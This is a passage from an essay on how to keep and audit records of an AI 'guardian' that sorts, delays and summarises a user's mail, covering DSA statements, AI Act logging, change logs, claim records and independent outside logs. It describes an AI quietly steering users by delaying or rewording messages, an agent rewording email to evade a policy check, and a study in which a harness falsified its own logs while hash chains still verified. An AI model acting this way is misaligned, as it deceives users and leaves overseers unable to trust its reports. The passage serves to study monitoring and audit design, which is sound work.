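An accurate label can still explain very little. In *Record Sufficiency*, the independent researcher Brandes (2026) set out ten questions that a record of a decision must answer if a later reader is to understand the decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes applied them to the DSA database, whose format can hold full answers to four of the questions, partial answers to two and no answers to the other four. Brandes then checked 25 real statements, each from a different platform.

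| Question | Can the format hold an answer? | Full answers in 25 statements |
|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 |
| On what material did someone decide it? | Fully | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Fully | 25 |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | Fully | 7 |
| What is the result, where and for how long? | Fully | 25 |
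| What does the result not establish? | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No | 1 |
| Can someone work through the decision again? | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

All 25 statements recorded who had acted and what they had done. Although the format has a field for reasons, 18 statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. Most of the 18 restated the rule or category, described the process or named no rule.

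The sample is small, and 23 of the statements date from a single day. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, with no independent human coder. The absence of an appeal route is less serious than it looks, because Article 17 requires that information in the statement sent to the user, and the study did not examine the statements users received.

For a guardian, the bigger concern is that labels leave out reasons. "Delayed" is equally accurate whether the delay helped the user or steered them. A defender of labels could answer that most items need no reasons. Brandes accepts that an ordinary event log is enough where nothing was in dispute, and few people will dispute the placing of a dentist's reminder. The guardian could add a line of explanation only when it departed from the user's instructions, but the guardian itself would decide when it had done so.

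### The AI Act's logging rule

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It does not specify what fields other high-risk systems must record, and it does not mention the order, timing or wording of messages.

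These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

A personal guardian would probably fall outside Article 12, because Annex III covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, but not sorting someone's private mail. Article 12 might still cover an employer's guardian that allocated tasks according to workers' behaviour, or a guardian intended to influence how people vote. The classification depends largely on the purpose the provider declares, and a provider that secretly steered its users would be unlikely to declare that purpose.

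Article 86, which Brandes also discusses, gives a right to an explanation only for certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Friedmann considers the AI Act only a partial answer to shadow banning. An obligation for guardians to keep labelled logs would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps a contract or a new law.

### The guardian chooses its own labels

The main objection to this view is that the party under scrutiny chooses the label, and it can obscure what it did without lying because several labels may be true at once. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, found this problem in the DSA database's 17 categories of violation. One is a catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms. Anything the terms prohibit is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can choose either the specific category or the vague one, and no rule determines which it should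 use. Similarly, a guardian that cut the energy supplier's letter down to "You don't need to do anything" could truthfully label the change "summarised", which sounds helpful.

Some entries in the database conflict with what platforms have disclosed elsewhere. In the sample studied by Kaushal and colleagues, X never reported using automation to detect content, but Trujillo and colleagues note that X's own transparency reports had disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation. Snapchat recorded notices from "Trusted Flaggers", an official role under the DSA, before the EU had established the role. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Snapchat had apparently confused the role with its own programme of the same name.

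In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for transparency reports and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo and colleagues still found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at all eight platforms. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Automated checks catch only some of this. The European Commission runs consistency checks on the database, according to its *General FAQ*. But one of the 25 sampled statements had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts, which would pass any test that the field was not blank. Brandes also wrote a deliberately false record of an invented decision, changing a split vote to a unanimous one. The record passed all four of the study's automated checks because its parts agreed with one another.

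The best reply is that labels stop the operator from concealing a delay while keeping the log entry true. The operator must either disclose the delay or falsely record that there was none, and an append-only log preserves the false entry as evidence. This is a modest deterrent, and it works only if someone can check whether the entry is true.

The scheme can also take away much of the guardian's choice over which label to apply. Ordinary software could label an item "delayed" if it appeared more than ten minutes after it arrived, and "changed" if the hash of the displayed text differed from that of the received text. An auditor could then compare a random sample of entries with the original messages, which for email are usually still in the mailbox. If 5% of a large set of entries had false labels, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

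Labels work for changes to timing and wording. The label "demoted" is harder to check because the auditor would need the relevance scores and the adjustments made to them, which a labelled log doesn't include.

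## The view that every change to order, timing and wording should be logged

An auditor checking whether a guardian demoted a message needs to know the message's position on arrival, its position on the screen, and the score or rule that moved it. Supporters of detailed logging want the guardian to record all of this for every message, along with the times and any changes in wording.

If every change is recorded, nobody has to decide in advance which moves count as demotions, whereas a labelled log leaves that decision to the guardian. The guardian just records that the dentist's reminder moved from fourth place to second and that the price comparison, originally first, was left out. Whoever reads the record can then work out which move mattered.

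### What supporters ask for

The most developed versions of this argument concern AI agents, which send emails, make payments or operate other software for a user. Researchers, developers and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026. Under the guidance on agents that followed, developers should log an agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning, including plans it rejected, and give users an interface for inspecting what the agent did for them. The guidance is mostly about agents that use tools, but it applies fairly well to a guardian that shortens a letter, because the guardian is also acting for its user.

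Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that nobody can hold an agent to account unless it leaves evidence good enough for an audit. They set five requirements. The record must contain the actions that matter ("action recoverability") and the circumstances around them ("lifecycle coverage"). An auditor must be able to tell from the record whether an action broke a stated rule ("policy checkability") and who was responsible ("responsibility attribution"). Nobody should be able to alter the record unnoticed ("evidence integrity"), which the hash chains and checkpoints described earlier are meant to prevent.

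They also distinguish between logging an action at all and recording it in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log might note that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data returned, and block-or-allow logs have the same weakness.

The circumstances can matter as much as the action. In one of their examples, an agent sends a customer an email. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent then changed the text, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or the agent had reworded it to evade a rule. Similarly, a guardian could draft a summary that included a deadline, discard it and show the user a version without the deadline, and the final text alone would not reveal the first draft.

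Nian and colleagues allow three answers for any rule: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that if none of the relevant entries contains a field the rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke it, however many entries there are. Suppose a user forbids the guardian to hold any message for more than an hour without permission. Checking this requires an arrival time, a display time and a record of permissions. A verdict log lacks the display time, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether the guardian obeyed the rule.

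Their framework handles only rules that software can check mechanically. "No summary may mislead the user" is outside it.

They also offer evidence that detailed logging is practical. Their research group built a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect and writes signed, chained records of them. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action over 1,000 actions, though the group acknowledges that it has not yet carried out an audit from start to finish. A guardian that also had to compare two versions of every message would probably need more time, but few users would notice an extra second before an email appeared.

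### Four levels of detail

A guardian's work can be logged at four levels, each containing more than the one before. The first two are the verdict log and the labelled log. The third, a change log, adds changes to position, time and wording. The fourth, a replayable record, also keeps the original messages, the displayed versions, the guardian's instructions and the model version, so that someone can rerun the step.

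| Soft intervention | Verdict log | Labelled log | Change log | Replayable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Misses it | "Delayed" | How long, and under which rule | Also whether the guardian would hold a similar message |
| Demotion by a separate rule | Misses it | "Demoted" | Both positions, the scores and the rule | Also what happens when the rule changes |
| Low score learned in training | Misses it | Misses it | Both positions and the score, but not the cause | Also how the score responds when the message changes |
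| Light rewording | Misses it | "Reworded" | Every changed word | Also how the guardian rewords similar messages |
| Omission from a summary | Misses it | "Summarised" | Which claims disappeared, if the record is right | Also both full texts, for checking |
| Slight lean across many messages | Misses it | Misses it | Visible to someone who compares many entries | Also testable on new messages |

Labels fail when a message gets a low score that the guardian learned to give in training. A change log at least shows that the message moved down the order. None of the four levels reveals a change that the guardian did not log.

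### Ranking records

Here is a ranking record for the invented inbox with the energy tariff, written when the user opened the inbox at 08:15. As with the landlord's email earlier, the final score is the relevance score multiplied by any adjustment. The record would also give the model version, say guardian-3.2, and the rules version.

| Message | Position on arrival | Relevance score | Rule applied | Final score | Position shown |
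|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison | 1 | 0.80 | Marketing: × 0.5, hold until 17:40 | 0.40 | None yet |
| Energy supplier | 2 | 0.66 | None | 0.66 | 3 |
| Friend | 3 | 0.58 | None | 0.58 | 4 |
| Dentist | 4 | 0.68 | None | 0.68 | 2 |
| Colleague | 5 | 0.70 | Work first: × 1.3 | 0.91 | 1 |

An auditor can sort the list again without the marketing rule. The comparison then comes second, behind only the colleague's request for slides, so the auditor knows to ask about that rule. If the rules file records who added each rule and when, the auditor can see whether the user asked for marketing to wait or the operator made that choice for them.

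The comparison is in the record even though it wasn't on the screen. A list of only the displayed messages would have shown four items in a reasonable order, with no sign that anything was missing.

Companies that run recommender systems, the software behind video feeds and shopping pages, have experience with this problem, and many keep impression logs. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) defines impressions as the items shown on users' screens, so a log of impressions alone would leave out the price comparison.

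Some companies keep much more. *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents 37 days of records from the short-video company Kuaishou, whose system starts each request with 8,000 candidate videos and narrows them to six. The records include a request number, a time, each video's position at two of the later stages, and examples of what the system filtered out at every stage. The 1.9 billion entries come from about 42,000 users, and nearly 89% of the videos in them were never shown to any of those users. Li and colleagues kept only a sample of the videos rejected early on because keeping them all would have taken too much storage, but a guardian with 200 items a day could keep every candidate.

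*From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar archive at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Taobao's ranking model scores hundreds of items per request, and systems of this kind usually discard the scores of items they don't show. Taobao now saves up to 200 of the highest-scoring unshown items per session, with times and component scores. The whole system increased storage by 0.46%. The motive was commercial. Feeding some of the saved items back into later recommendations increased the number of new categories users came across by 3.47%.

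Even a large log can lack a field that an auditor needs. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) audited another video dataset, KuaiRand, in which the system sometimes replaced a recommended video with one chosen at random. The random videos give a reference point for what the ranking does. Among matched users and videos, people watched an average of 34% of a video that the system had chosen, but 13% of a random one. However, the data didn't include each video's position in the list or which video each random one had replaced, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't analyse the effect of position, although they had started with more than a million rows.

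### Delay records

A delay record needs at least an arrival time and a display time. For the price comparison it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Item | email-9102 |
| Arrived | 07:05 |
| Released to the inbox | 17:40 |
| First on the screen | 17:52 |
| Rule | Marketing: hold until 17:40 |
| Deadline in the text | 18:00 |

Release and display are separate because a message can sit in an inbox that nobody has open. The guardian is responsible for the wait until 17:40, and the user for the remaining 12 minutes. Kuaishou's records similarly have a field for whether the person saw a video that the system had sent, since people may close the app first.

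The deadline gives a better measure of harm than the length of the delay. The user could have acted on the offer for 655 minutes, from 07:05 to 18:00, and the guardian used up 635 of them:

(17:40 − 07:05) / (18:00 − 07:05) = 635 / 655 ≈ 97%

The same delay to the dentist's reminder about Thursday would have mattered very little to the user. But a guardian that misread the deadline would also record the wrong date in this field.

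### Where word-by-word comparison fails

A diff of the two texts works well for light editing. If the guardian had changed the colleague's "by noon" to "when you can", the diff would contain only those two phrases, and anyone could see that the guardian had removed a deadline.

A diff works badly for the friend's message. The guardian changed "Get away from that supplier! They overcharged me for months and I'm still fighting for my £200" to "I had a billing problem with that supplier and I'm sorting it out." It removed 13 of the 17 words, keeping only "that supplier" and "and I'm", and added nine. The diff shows that the message was rewritten, but the reader still has to compare the two versions to notice that the advice to leave and the £200 are missing. The diff also reveals nearly the whole original, so when a message is heavily rewritten, a change log is about as private as a replayable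 record.

Summaries are harder still, because a good summary also removes most of the words. The supplier wrote: "Your tariff ends tonight. If you do nothing, you will pay £28 a month more." Compare two possible summaries:

- "Act tonight or pay £28 a month extra."
- "Your tariff changes tonight. You don't need to do anything."

Both versions keep exactly five of the original 15 words in their original order. They are equally faithful by that count, but the user would read one as advice to act and the other as advice not to bother.

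### Claim records

An alternative is to compare claims instead of words. The software splits the original into separate statements and marks each as kept, weakened or dropped in the version the user saw. The energy inbox would produce this record:

| Claim in the original | Words shown to the user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier: the tariff ends tonight | "Your tariff changes tonight" | Weakened |
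| Supplier: doing nothing means paying more | None | Dropped |
| Supplier: the increase is £28 a month | None | Dropped |
| Friend: leave that supplier | None | Dropped |
| Friend: they overcharged me for months | "I had a billing problem" | Weakened |
| Friend: I'm still fighting to get the money back | "I'm sorting it out" | Weakened |
| Friend: the amount is £200 | None | Dropped |

Every change makes the supplier look better or switching seem less urgent, and this pattern is much easier to see here than in a diff.

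The table leaves out "You don't need to do anything", a sentence in the summary that matches no claim in the supplier's letter. A record that starts from the original can't include such a sentence, so the software must also check each claim in the summary against the original and mark any without a source as "added". Otherwise it would miss errors like Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione.

No guardian is known to keep such records, but similar techniques exist. *Rank, Don't Generate* (Guigue, 2026) used a language model to split product reviews into single statements, then grouped paraphrases so that each point appeared once. Deciding what counts as a paraphrase is the difficult part of a claim record too. A program that matches too loosely might treat "ends" and "changes" as the same and mark the claim as kept. Showing the words from both versions, as the table does for the weakened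 claims, lets a reader overrule the program.

Counting how many claims a summary keeps would be a mistake, because claims differ in importance. A summary of a landlord's letter could keep nine of its ten claims and still do harm if it left out the deadline for objecting to a rent rise.

### Scores and reasons may not be causes

A ranking record contains a score, and the guidance on agents recommends recording the reasoning as well. Both the score and the reasoning may be accurate and still not explain why the guardian AI moved a message.

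A later step may have overridden the score. In the Kuaishou system, a re-ranking stage follows the main ranking and factors in variety and the company's business objectives to determine what people see. A record that stopped at the main ranking would contain accurate scores that hadn't decided the outcome. An easy check is to sort the messages by final score. If the result doesn't match the order on the screen, the record is missing a step.

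A logged score also doesn't show why the model rated a message high or low. Scores are predictions, which can be consistently too high or too low. Taobao's model predicted 14.7% more clicks than users made on items in categories they hadn't seen recently, compared with 4.2% more on other items. If a guardian's model underestimated how much its user cared about messages from new senders, the log would record low scores for those messages. An auditor would see the same low scores if an operator had trained the model to bury competitors' offers.

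Reasons written in plain language are easier to read but less dependable. Some systems are designed to produce them separately from the decision. *X-KGRank* (2026) describes a film recommender in which one model's scores determine the ranking and a language model then writes a two-sentence explanation. The explanation can cite real facts, such as a film the user rated highly, but it played no part in the ranking. When the same model makes the decision and explains it, the two are harder to separate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers are "questionably faithful", partly because a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation.

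Rastogi (2026) tested this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Language models chose among short profiles to answer a question, then named a fact that a rejected profile lacked, such as a director's date of death. Rastogi added a sentence stating that fact to the profile and asked again. If the missing fact had been the reason for the rejection, the model should have become more likely to choose that profile.

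In one set of tests with three models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A second group of models showed no clear effect, and neither did the original three when they had six options instead of four. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the "missing" fact was already in the profile. These were small open models, so the figures may not hold for the leading systems of 2026.

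A guardian should still log its reasons, because an auditor can test them. If it wrote "held: no deadline mentioned" beside the price comparison, the auditor could see that the reason was false, because the message contains the words "by 18:00". Testing a true reason, such as "marketing", is harder and requires a replayable record.

### Running a decision again

Suppose the auditor replaces the energy offer with a broadband offer that has the same saving and deadline, then runs the guardian again with the same rules. If the broadband offer appears at once, "marketing" doesn't explain the delay to the energy offer. One result could come from a quirk of the wording, so the auditor would need to try many variations.

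The comparison is fair only if the guardian gives the same answer when nothing has changed. Rastogi repeated 1,264 questions without edits and got the same choice every time. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text. Many products add some randomness, so a single rerun proves little. A replayable record should therefore include the decoding settings as well as the model version.

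The log should also include the exact layout of the guardian's instructions. In an early version of the experiment, Rastogi put one instruction in a separate message instead of adding it to the existing one. For one model, this changed the measured probability by a factor of about ten in more than a third of cases. An auditor who rebuilt the guardian's instructions from a description could get a different result just because the layout was different.

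The operator would have to keep the old model and let others run it, and may not want to. One precedent is the release that accompanied *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020), which included logs from ZOZO, a large Japanese online fashion retailer, and the exact programs that had chosen which items to show.

Recommender research has another method, which needs no rerun but does require some randomness. If a system sometimes chooses at random, it can log the probability of each choice. Researchers can then estimate the effect of a different policy by giving more weight to choices that the old policy rarely made. Let yᵢ be 1 if the user opened an offer on morning i and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the logged probability of putting it first. Over n mornings, the estimated rate of opening if the offer had always been first is:

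V = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

The sum includes only the mornings when the offer was actually first. Suppose the guardian puts an offer first with probability 0.1 on each of 100 mornings, and the user opens six of the offers it puts first. The estimated open rate is (1/100) × 6/0.1, or 60%. If the user opens only 10% of offers in their usual place, that placement greatly reduces the attention those senders get.

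The logged probability has to be right, so *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a service that logs each decision as it makes it. Its designers found that existing systems often ignored or mishandled this step. Public data was also scarce, and *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) presented what it called the first public dataset with accurately logged probabilities for this type of problem.

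A guardian could use the method for newsletters and offers, but few users would want it to shuffle letters from their landlord. And if a rule always holds marketing until the evening, the probability of showing it earlier is zero, so the log has no data for estimating the effect of showing it earlier.

### Who would read all this

Most users would not read the full log. A day of 200 messages would produce 200 entries with perhaps a dozen fields each. Developers of AI agents already find that people who face many confirmation requests start approving them without looking, and reading a log takes more effort than pressing a button. Users are more likely to look up a single message after something has gone wrong, for example when they saw an offer only eight minutes before it closed. The records above are short enough for that.

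Researchers and auditors have the patience to read detailed logs but often can't get access to them. According to *ContentWise Impressions* (2020), most industrial datasets with impressions (records of what users were shown) were either private or could not be redistributed. Logs of a personal inbox would be even more sensitive, so an auditor would probably see only a sample.

It helps to decide in advance which claims the logs should be able to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent is checkable only if someone has specified the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We never hold urgent mail" does not meet this standard. "In December 2026, every message with a stated deadline appeared at least two hours before it" comes much closer. The price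 comparison, released 20 minutes before the offer closed, would alone refute it. Confirming it would take reliable records for every message with a stated deadline that month.

Ordinary software could check claims like that every night and tell the user only about failures, such as "One message waited more than ten hours under a rule you didn't set." The software can't judge whether a summary was misleading, so the user might use a second AI to read the logs for that. There is some reason to think this could work, because the warden in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues protected people from a stronger model's manipulation.

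But a guardian's descriptions of its own work can mislead an AI that reads its logs. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to judge pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by older software. They kept the texts the same while showing true labels, swapped labels or an impressive but meaningless badge. The irrelevant labels changed both the judges' verdicts and the reasons they gave. A guardian's log would be full of such labels, and an entry reading "shortened for clarity" might lead the AI reading the log to judge the guardian's cuts more leniently.

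Tapwal and colleagues got more stable judgments by making the judge work in a fixed order. The judge first wrote notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and could not change them afterwards. It then scored the summaries and chose between them. A log reader could similarly list the claims in the supplier's letter and in the summary before seeing the guardian's label or reasons.

It would also need protection from the messages themselves. If a stranger's email contained hidden instructions aimed at the guardian, a replayable record would preserve them, and the second AI would read them too.

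The second AI also has to choose which of the day's 200 entries to mention, so its report is another summary. It can attach the original and displayed texts to each warning so that the user can check them. The entries it leaves out don't get this check, so a second AI with the same training or sponsor as the guardian could overlook the changes the user most needs to know about.

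## The view that someone other than the guardian must keep the record

A second AI that reads the guardian's log can judge only what the log contains. The guardian or its operator writes every entry, whether the log holds one-word verdicts or full texts. Supporters of independent records therefore want another party to record the same events, so that an auditor can compare the two accounts.

To find entries missing from a company's books, financial auditors start with outside records, such as confirmations from customers, and look for each one in the books. Zhao argues that logs of AI agents need the same check. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it has an entry for everything that happened. Signatures and the hash chains described earlier protect only integrity.

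### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao's main example is an invented firm whose AI agent summarises and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim about March 2026: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, a person had already approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The three possible verdicts match the answers that Nian and colleagues allow, but they cover the whole month instead of one action:

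- **Supported:** the evidence covers every such email, and each one followed the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email broke it.
- **Undecidable:** the records settle neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

The auditor has three logs, written by the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. For one email, the gateway recorded a delivery and the agent recorded that someone had clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the permission server recorded no matching permission. If the server's log is complete for that period, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

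For another email, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. The missing permission may have existed, so the auditor can't treat its absence as a violation, and that email is undecidable.

The last case is closest to a guardian's. The agent's log is signed and chained and passes every check, but it contains three emails and the gateway's log contains four. Without the gateway's log, nobody would have noticed the difference. The agent may have dropped an entry, or a person may have sent the extra email from the same account.

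### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

Zhao proves that no amount of cryptography closes this gap. The proof compares two possible histories that leave the same records.

Suppose that in history A, 199 messages reach a guardian, which shows them all faithfully and logs all 199. In history B, a 200th message arrives, an email from the landlord. The guardian cuts the deadline out of it and logs only the other 199. The two logs are identical, including every hash, signature and checkpoint:

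L(A) = L(B), so V(L(A)) = V(L(B))

Here L is the log a history produces, and V is the verdict an auditor's rule gives based on that log. A rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both histories. Since "supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A, "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong.

A guardian that always behaved well would leave the same log as one that committed a single violation and didn't log it. The guardian's log alone can therefore never support a claim that it always behaved well. Checkpoints don't help, because an unlogged violation is already missing when the operator sends out the log's hash.

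The proof assumes that the guardian may omit events but never invents them. Dropping this assumption wouldn't make the log sufficient, since both histories would still be possible. Zhao also assumes that the outside writer's records are accurate and beyond the guardian's control, and this assumption matters more. A mail gateway that lost an hour of its own log could not support the claim for that hour. Zhao says nobody has tested the method yet, and the firm's records are made up for teaching.

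### The test with 28 false records

Experimental evidence supports the narrower point about hash chains. Harnesses are the programs that connect a language model to its tools, and they also write the log of what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 harnesses and similar frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

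They then gave one harness, the coding assistant aider, a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model never made, that the model had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed the hashes from whatever it wrote.

Meanwhile, a separate process that aider couldn't control logged the traffic between aider and the model. Dai and colleagues compared this log with aider's own, treating entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in aider's as fabrications. The comparison caught all 28.

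Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this was their easiest test, since they knew beforehand what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs and used a model from a different company. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another test, with five log formats, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, until the researchers extended the list of harmless mismatches after seeing them.

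Omissions also happened without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for multiple or faulty requests left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those logs looked wrong.

Dai and colleagues also found that neither of the two AI models they tested as log readers could tell logs with omissions from honest ones. They asked each model directly whether each aider log was a faithful account. The models flagged 7 and 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but they also flagged 5 of 13 and 11 of 14 honest logs. They did much better with the invented sentence, which one model caught every time and the other 11 times.

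These results come from five harnesses and 14 coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. The researchers also assumed that whoever runs the outside log is honest. An operator who controlled both logs could make them agree, so the researchers looked for a copy the operator didn't hold. The company that supplied the model had stored all 708 calls from one set of runs, and its copies matched the outside log exactly.

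The results apply only partly to guardians. A coding harness is supposed to store the model's words unchanged, so any mismatch is suspicious. But a guardian is supposed to shorten messages, so an outside record would show differences between nearly every letter and its summary that day, including the supplier's. Someone would still have to decide which differences mattered.

### "The guardian never changed the meaning of a message"

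An operator might well want to advertise this claim, but nobody can check it as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period or a set of records, or define a change of meaning. According to Zhao, the method can't cover rules that depend on meaning. The best an auditor can do is replace the claim with a narrower one that software can test. The worksheet below is an invented example.

| Element | Entry |
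|---|---|
| Policy | Rule M-1, version 1: for senders on the user's list, the text on the screen contains every date, time and sum of money in the original, and no others |
| Items and period | Every email from those senders that the guardian displayed, 1–31 December 2026 |
| Record of arrivals | Full text and arrival time, written by the mail server |
| Record of display | Text, position and time on the screen, written by the phone's operating system |
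| Guardian's record | Change log, written by the guardian |
| Decision rule | One mismatch contradicts the claim. Support requires complete arrival and display records with no mismatch. Anything else is undecidable |
| Out of reach | Tone, emphasis and what the user understood |

The energy supplier is on the user's list, and the guardian's summary of its email left out the extra £28 a month, so this one email contradicts the claim. The auditor can establish that without the guardian's log or any other email from December. If the phone had stopped recording for three days, the record could no longer support the claim, but this email would still contradict it.

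Rule M-1 flags some harmless changes and misses some harmful ones. If the guardian shortens a dentist's "moved from 10:30 to 11:00" to "now at 11:00", it breaks the rule but does no harm. The softened threat from earlier, "I'd appreciate this today, as I'm considering legal advice", passes because it keeps the word "today". An operator who met M-1 all month could justifiably advertise that it met M-1, but not the broader claim.

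### A record on each side of the guardian

M-1 needs two records, one of what went into the guardian and one of what came out. A single outside record may not be enough. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues rewrote a failed test as a pass before the result reached either the model or the outside log of its traffic, so the log contained the same false pass. A separate record of how the test program had ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

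With a mail server's copy and a record from the phone, an auditor can make these comparisons:

| Mismatch | What it means |
|---|---|
| On the server, missing from the guardian's log | The guardian failed to log a message |
| "Allowed" in the log, never on the screen | The guardian held it, or placed it below where the user stopped |
| On the screen, not on the server | The guardian invented it, or it came by another route |
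| On both, with different words | The guardian shortened or reworded it |

In the energy inbox, the server's record would show that the price comparison had arrived by 08:15, and the phone's record would show that it wasn't on the screen. Together, they would prove that the guardian withheld it when the user first looked. The auditor would still have to rely on the guardian's own log for the release time of 17:40.

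The server could also number the messages as they arrive. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what AI agents do, has outside recorders give each event the next number in a series. If the guardian's log skips from message 56 to message 58, anyone can see the gap. This works only for the channels that a recorder covers, so numbering at the mail server would not reveal missing posts or missing messages from other AIs.

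These records help only if the guardian's operator doesn't write them. Google runs both Gmail's servers and the AI that summarises the mail on them, so a Gmail server's copy wouldn't independently record what that AI received. A display record on an iPhone that also runs Apple's summaries would have the same problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit's independence by who carries it out, which AI models it relies on and where its evidence comes from. By that standard, an audit based on the operator's own logs is "a narrative, not evidence".

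Senders are an overlooked source of this record. The landlord has a copy of the email in a sent folder, and many mail servers sign outgoing messages, which lets an auditor confirm that a copy is genuine. Each sender holds only their own messages, so relying on them doesn't give anyone new access to the whole inbox. But someone has to ask the senders for their copies, and a person who never saw the landlord's deadline has no reason to ask.

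### Testing from outside

Auditors can also test a guardian without its records, by controlling what goes in.

The simplest method is to send seeded messages, whose wording and timing the auditor already knows. The Markup's timing of links on X was a test of this kind. For the energy case, an auditor could send a test account 40 pairs of identically worded offers, one from the supplier that pays the operator and one from a rival, and note which appears higher. If the order were random, the chance of the paying supplier appearing higher in 30 or more of the 40 pairs would be about 1 in 900.

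Paired accounts vary the user instead of the message. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, turned this into a regulatory test. It applies to any rule of the form "the filter should behave similarly for these two users", where the users are alike except in one respect, such as their politics. The auditor runs the filter on both, estimates from each feed the numbers that describe its content, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance allows. When one number describes the feed, the filter fails if:

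(θ − θ′)² × I(θ) ≥ (2/m) × χ²(1 − ε)

Here θ and θ′ are the estimates from the two feeds, and m is the number of items in each. I(θ) measures how precisely one item reveals θ. The last factor is a standard statistical threshold, and ε is the rate of false accusations the auditor will accept. At ε = 5%, the threshold is 3.84.

Suppose two test accounts receive the same mail, but one belongs to a customer of the paying supplier and the other to a customer of a rival. The auditor takes 100 messages that the guardian placed near the top of each inbox, counts the offers to switch, and finds 30 in the inbox of the rival's customer and 15 in the other. For a share, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the left side is 0.15² / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.107. The right side is 0.02 × 3.84, or about 0.077, so the guardian fails. With counts of 30 and 20, the left side would be 0.048 and the guardian would pass. With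 1,000 messages from each inbox, the guardian would fail if the gap were four or five percentage points.

The test requires no personal data or knowledge of how the filter works. Cen and Shah also prove that, under certain statistical conditions, it protects even a reader who believes everything in the feed, though part of this guarantee holds only as feeds grow very long. The test covers only the pairs that the auditor tries. An auditor who ran 100 independent pairs at ε = 5% would almost certainly fail a compliant filter at least once, so the test must allow for a few failures. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends paired tests to audits over time, during which the filter may change.

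Cen and Shah find that more varied feeds pass their test more easily, because variety makes a given difference harder to distinguish from chance. They welcome this as an incentive for social media platforms to show people a wider range of views, but a guardian's operator could exploit it by shuffling newsletters to hide a bias.

The remaining method is data donation, in which volunteers give the auditor copies of what arrived and what they saw. This gives the auditor real inboxes instead of invented ones. But people who volunteer may be unlike those who don't, and their inboxes contain messages from people who never agreed to take part. The number of messages can also make the sample look larger than it is. If 500 volunteers each donated a month of 200 messages a day, the auditor would have three million rows from only 500 people.

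### A TikTok audit that found two answers

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, July 2026) showed how much an outside record matters. Ibrahim and Girmay wanted to know whether TikTok was quietly suppressing one side in three political disputes, so they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April. This gave them 556,946 observations.

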